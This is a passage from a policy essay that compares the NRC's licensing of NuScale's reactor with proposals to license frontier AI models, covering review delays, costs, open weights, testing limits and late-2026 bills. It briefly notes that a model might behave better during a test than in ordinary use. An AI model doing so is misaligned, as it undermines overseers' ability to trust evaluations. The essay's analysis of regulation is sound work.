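The NRC issued these permits under new orders from Congress, which had been pressing it to modernize since before NuScale's certification. A law that took effect in 2019 required it to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. Another, in 2024, cut the hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants, to $148 in the 2025 financial year, less than half the normal rate. The new licensing rules, called Part 53, were not final until 30 March 2026. Longstreth and colleagues note that a 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report predicted that writing such rules would take years and probably would not make licensing faster. The rules did take years. It is too early to judge whether they will make licensing faster, though Longstreth and colleagues report that early reviews of Part 53 found significant improvements.

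President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against very remote risks. It told the agency to revise all its regulations, cut staff outside reactor licensing, and set deadlines for its decisions (18 months for new reactors), backed by limits on fees. As a result, the NRC is working on more than 25 new sets of rules. One is a proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, published in July 2026, which runs to 553 pages according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

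The NRC completed the first major change to its reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026. Companies that have tested a reactor for the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the Pentagon) may use the results when they apply for a commercial licence. The order had said that the NRC should not revisit risks those departments had already dealt with. The rule is somewhat more cautious, because applicants must show how the earlier approval satisfies the NRC's own requirements and deal with any differences in design, site or hazards (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

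Nieh told reporters, "This is not a shortcut," but Lyman was less sure. In Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), he insisted that the NRC must keep making its own safety judgements and not copy other agencies'. He called its licensing procedures, "for all their flaws", far more rigorous and open than the two departments'.

Other critics worry about the agency's independence and staffing. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supports nuclear power, warned that firing a commissioner and installing members of Trump's cost-cutting team at the NRC could weaken public support for the industry. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing, but they think too much reorganization could slow the agency down, and they ask for enough staff in the most important offices. The order partly addresses this objection by exempting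 reactor licensing from its cuts, but the exemption doesn't cover the rest of the agency, whose work includes overseeing operating plants.

The fear has a precedent. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, permitted construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said there was not enough information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues think popular accounts exaggerated the danger, but the episode fed doubts about the regulator. Congress eventually split the two jobs and created the NRC to handle only safety.

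None of this proves that the reviews of 2025 and 2026 missed anything. NRC staff found that TVA's application met every requirement for a construction permit, and the quick reviews may simply have wasted less time. Better evidence will come when the NRC examines the finished designs for operating licences, which is years away for both plants. The faster reviews suggest that some of the time NuScale spent was avoidable, but how much is unclear, because the new applicants took a different route and asked for a different kind of permission.

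### NuScale in late 2026

NuScale now has two approved designs and no plant under construction. On the day the Idaho project ended, Hopkins pointed to plans for two twelve-module plants to power data centres in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Three years later, the company was still preparing for possible orders. *What NuScale Power (SMR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Jones, 2026) reports that NuScale had an agreement with Doosan to make parts for its first module, while ENTRA1 Energy, the partner meant to develop the plants, was still finalizing terms.

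Hopkins said in November 2026 that NuScale had moved "from development to physical production" of its first commercial module. The Department of Energy wrote in May 2025 that Doosan already had twelve modules in production, so "production" evidently refers to different stages of manufacture in the two statements. NuScale has also been doing engineering work for a 462-megawatt plant in Romania, the same size as the one planned for Idaho.

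NuScale's most important domestic prospect is a power deal with TVA, the utility that now holds a permit to build a competitor's reactor. The deal was still unsigned in November. *NuScale Power (NYSE: SMR) Posts $43.65M Quarterly Loss* (Scott, 2026) reports sales of $281,000 for the quarter.

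## Would licensing an AI model resemble certifying a reactor?

Licensing an AI model would work in the same basic way as certifying a reactor. The developer would test its product and give the results to a government body, which could refuse permission. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They stress that the tests and the power to refuse support each other, because a company has reason to test more thoroughly when a regulator can reject its product.

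Reactors and AI models are very different products, however. A reactor stays on one site for decades and does one job. People can copy or alter an AI model, a better one may replace it within months, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do. Some of NuScale's difficulties would therefore be worse for AI, while others would depend on how a government designed the licence.

### How long a review would take

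The NRC scheduled 42 months for NuScale's safety review, and few AI models stay competitive for that long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate held for three and a half years, the cost would fall by a factor of 13<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 7,900. A job that cost $1,000 when a developer applied for a licence would cost about 13 cents on a newer model when the licence arrived. The developer would have approval for a product that nobody wanted, much as NuScale did with its 50-megawatt module.

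This is only an illustration, since no prominent AI proposal sets a 42-month review. The same calculation gives much smaller losses for shorter waits.

| Length of wait | Where that length comes from | Fall in cost during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Early government access under the June 2026 order | 1.2-fold |
| 90 days | Early access in a draft of that order | 1.9-fold |
| 18 months | Deadline for NRC decisions on new reactors | 47-fold |
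| 42 months | NRC schedule for NuScale's safety review | 7,900-fold |

A model that waited 90 days would lose almost half its price advantage but would probably still be worth selling. A short licensing deadline would therefore remove most of the problem if it covered the whole process, including legal steps like those that delayed NuScale's certification after the safety review.

Regulators may also become faster. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). An AI regulator could presumably use similar tools.

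Some supporters of regulation still worry that government moves much more slowly than AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that models that could barely program four years earlier now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A review as long as NuScale's would have lasted through most of that change.

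### What it would cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. That trend implies a little over $400 million for such a run in 2026, mainly for chips and energy, although actual spending may be higher. Adding NuScale's $500 million would more than double the estimated cost.

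But NuScale spent much of its $500 million on engineering it needed anyway, and the NRC's own fees came to about $70 million. AI companies already test their models too, so a licence would add only the cost of any extra tests, the paperwork and the fees. Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that the main cost of getting a medicine approved comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. A $70 million fee would add about a sixth to the cost of a $400 million training run, an increase a leading developer could afford.

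A university laboratory or a start-up adapting somebody else's model could not. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some forms of AI regulation could favour powerful incumbents and reduce competition. Yet Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests that approval may work best in the kind of industry critics fear licensing would create, one with only a few large companies, because a regulator can keep track of them.

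Exempting less capable models would spare most small developers from licensing. Those near the threshold would still have to pay for it before they had anything to sell, as NuScale did, though the government could reduce their fees, as Congress did for advanced reactors in 2024.

### When a change needs a new review

NuScale needed a second approval when it made its module more powerful. It is harder to say when an AI model has become a different product. A developer can fine-tune a model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or connect it to software that lets it carry out tasks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either step can change how dangerous the model is. They also think a newly trained model might not count as new if it closely resembles an existing one.

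Developers might have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault if a regulator reviewed every change, but a regulator that reviewed only new models would miss harmful alterations to old ones. NuScale's second review was shorter partly because NRC staff already knew much of the design. As a compromise, an AI regulator could likewise examine only what had changed, and let developers make urgent safety fixes first and report them afterwards.

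The regulator would still need to know which changes mattered. NuScale could state its reactor's new heat output in advance, but an AI developer may not know how a change affected a model until it runs tests.

This approach works less well for open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and alter the model. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that many of the companies using such models could test them as rigorously as the original developer, or that a regulator could easily check those companies' compliance. Nobody could secretly rebuild a NuScale reactor. A licence for the original open-weight model would give little assurance about its altered copies, and the regulator could not recall them.

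### What tests can establish

Engineers can calculate how heat and water move through a reactor. They can also work through an accident step by step and estimate how likely each failure is. The NRC's commissioners relied partly on such estimates when they settled the dispute over NuScale's block valves.

Lyons and Howell argue that AI behaviour involves uncertainty that tests cannot bound, and Carpenter and Ezell share this worry. A drug regulator knows that many medicines can damage the liver, and can measure how often a new one does so in a large group of patients. AI has few such established measures. Testers often rely on red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but this tends to reveal only the dangers they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.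 A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

These are good reasons not to treat a licence as proof of safety, but they don't justify relying on the developer instead, because its own tests have the same limits. Reactor physics didn't remove every doubt about NuScale either, since its steam generator still needed analysis when the NRC certified the reactor. But unlike an AI regulator, the NRC could describe the remaining problem precisely and assign it to a later applicant.

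Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose work has included nuclear plants, draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear comparison. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, published by TIME in 2023, she argued that AI companies that liken their technology to nuclear weapons should accept nuclear standards of scrutiny, which require the developer to demonstrate safety. Her paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, from the same year, proposes assessing AI within an "operational design domain", the specific conditions in which a system is meant to work. This would make the tests more informative, since an assessor could ask what might go wrong in a hospital, for example. But developers sell the leading models for almost any use, so Khlaaf's approach may suit a licence for a particular application better than one for the model itself.

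Regulators can also check how a company works. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An inspector can establish whether a company ran a required test or protected its weights from theft, even if nobody can predict everything the model will do. These checks provide less assurance than the NRC seeks for a reactor.

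### What each regulator is trying to prevent

The NRC mainly tries to prevent plants from releasing radiation. While it was reviewing NuScale's design, no reactor of that design existed, so none could have an accident. A finished AI model may be dangerous before its release, because its developer can use it internally and someone could steal it. Carpenter and Ezell note that an abandoned drug, by contrast, usually goes unused. A licence that applied only at release would miss these dangers, which is one reason *Certified Safe* proposed checks before training as well.

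Harm from AI may also spread more easily. A reactor accident is worst near the plant, but criminals could use a stolen or openly published model against computers in many countries at once. Licensing in one country would not stop them from using a model developed elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international coordination matters more for AI than for medicines.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, argued for government oversight of advanced models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences. It would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, and warned that licensing could be an excessive burden on the models of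 the time. Mythos, with its hacking ability, is closer to the sort of model the paper was about.

Delay also has different consequences in the two industries. Without NuScale's plant, the utilities that had signed up for its power had to get electricity elsewhere. Delaying a useful AI model could slow work in many fields, as Thierer and Chilson argue, but its customers would usually still have the previous model and would lose only the improvement while the review lasted. Delaying a model that is good at hacking could also protect people in a way that waiting for NuScale's certification did not, because defenders with early access can repair software before attackers can use the model.

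### Whether a government could run the system

Guha and colleagues ask whether complying with a proposed AI rule would reduce the targeted harm at a reasonable cost, and whether developers and the government could make the rule work at all. They see problems with licensing on both counts. They think it is hard to write standards for a general-purpose model that apply regardless of how people use it, and they expect difficulties with supervision and enforcement.

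Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. Writing in about 2023, they found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers towards making a dangerous virus as chatbots had given in a widely reported study. They suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. That was a reasonable criticism of the evidence then available, but models have since become far more capable. The argument also does not apply easily to hacking, because an attacker may need little more than a computer. They wrote, too, that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI. The classified tests required by the June 2026 order suggest that the government now has some of the necessary expertise, at least in hacking.

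Enforcement would still require many people. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even under an established regulator, companies may not keep their promises. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had agreed to carry out. A nuclear regulator's job is easier in one respect, because a company can hardly build a reactor unnoticed. Training a frontier model needs large data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power might detect an unlicensed run. This would become harder if training became much cheaper.

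Carpenter and Ezell think governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as requirements to report tests and accidents, and start requiring approval for models once the tests improve. American drug regulation developed in this way. A 1906 law let the government remove harmful drugs from sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and after 1962 companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. The problem is that this took more than half a century. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before governments learn what they need to, and that the most severe risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

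### Other ways to design a licence

A government could license the developer instead of each model. It would check the company's security, testing and management, and the company could then release models without seeking approval for each one. This would avoid the repeated approvals that NuScale needed and suit products that change every few weeks. But the regulator would be relying on the company's procedures to catch a dangerous model, so it would need the power to inspect the company and suspend its licence.

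A threshold would exempt models that could do little harm. *Certified Safe* based its threshold on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure before training starts. This measure becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether it was exempt.

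Fixed deadlines would limit delay, but a regulator that ran out of time might approve a model it did not understand or reject one that was safe. Resident inspectors could reduce this danger by studying the model during development, so that the regulator already knew something about it when the company applied. Legislators would also have to specify what happens if a review is unfinished at the deadline.

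Congress has also considered rules that would not require approval. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Like nuclear regulation, this would put the burden of proof on the company, but the company would not have to wait for approval.

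### Proposals from late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Anthropic has begun applying a 14-day version of this wait to itself.

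The proposal would avoid NuScale's open-ended wait, and evaluators with access similar to employees' could look things up themselves, whereas the NRC's staff often sent formal questions. But a regulator would have to decide which models were "much stronger", which would bring back the problem of deciding when a product is new. Amodei also wants some delay for its own sake. He opposes stopping AI development, but thinks companies need to slow down enough to make it safe. The argument from NuScale depends on treating every month of waiting as a loss, so it does not rebut the view that the time itself has value.

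Amodei has an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic could meet such requirements more easily than a new competitor. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic.

The other November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is a short, unsigned document that borrows directly from nuclear regulation. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, with stronger safeguards at each higher level, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear hazards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and facilities, an arrangement based on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

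Graduated levels could avoid one of NuScale's main difficulties, having to justify exceptions to rules written for larger and more complicated reactors. But the levels would be harder to set for AI, because an inspector cannot measure the danger in a model as they can measure the radioactive material in a building. The framework gives the agencies six months to publish the levels, which looks optimistic given that the NRC needed about seven years to write its new rules for advanced reactors. The framework also does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release, so it is unclear whether this would be a licensing system.

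Formal licensing returned to Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to NuScale's certification because it would require approval before the release of each advanced model. Independent organizations would test the models, which might shorten the queue at the regulator, but someone would have to check that these organizations were competent and impartial. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

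The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. This would cover the period before release, which an ordinary product licence does not. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a given level of performance would fall 47-fold in that time.
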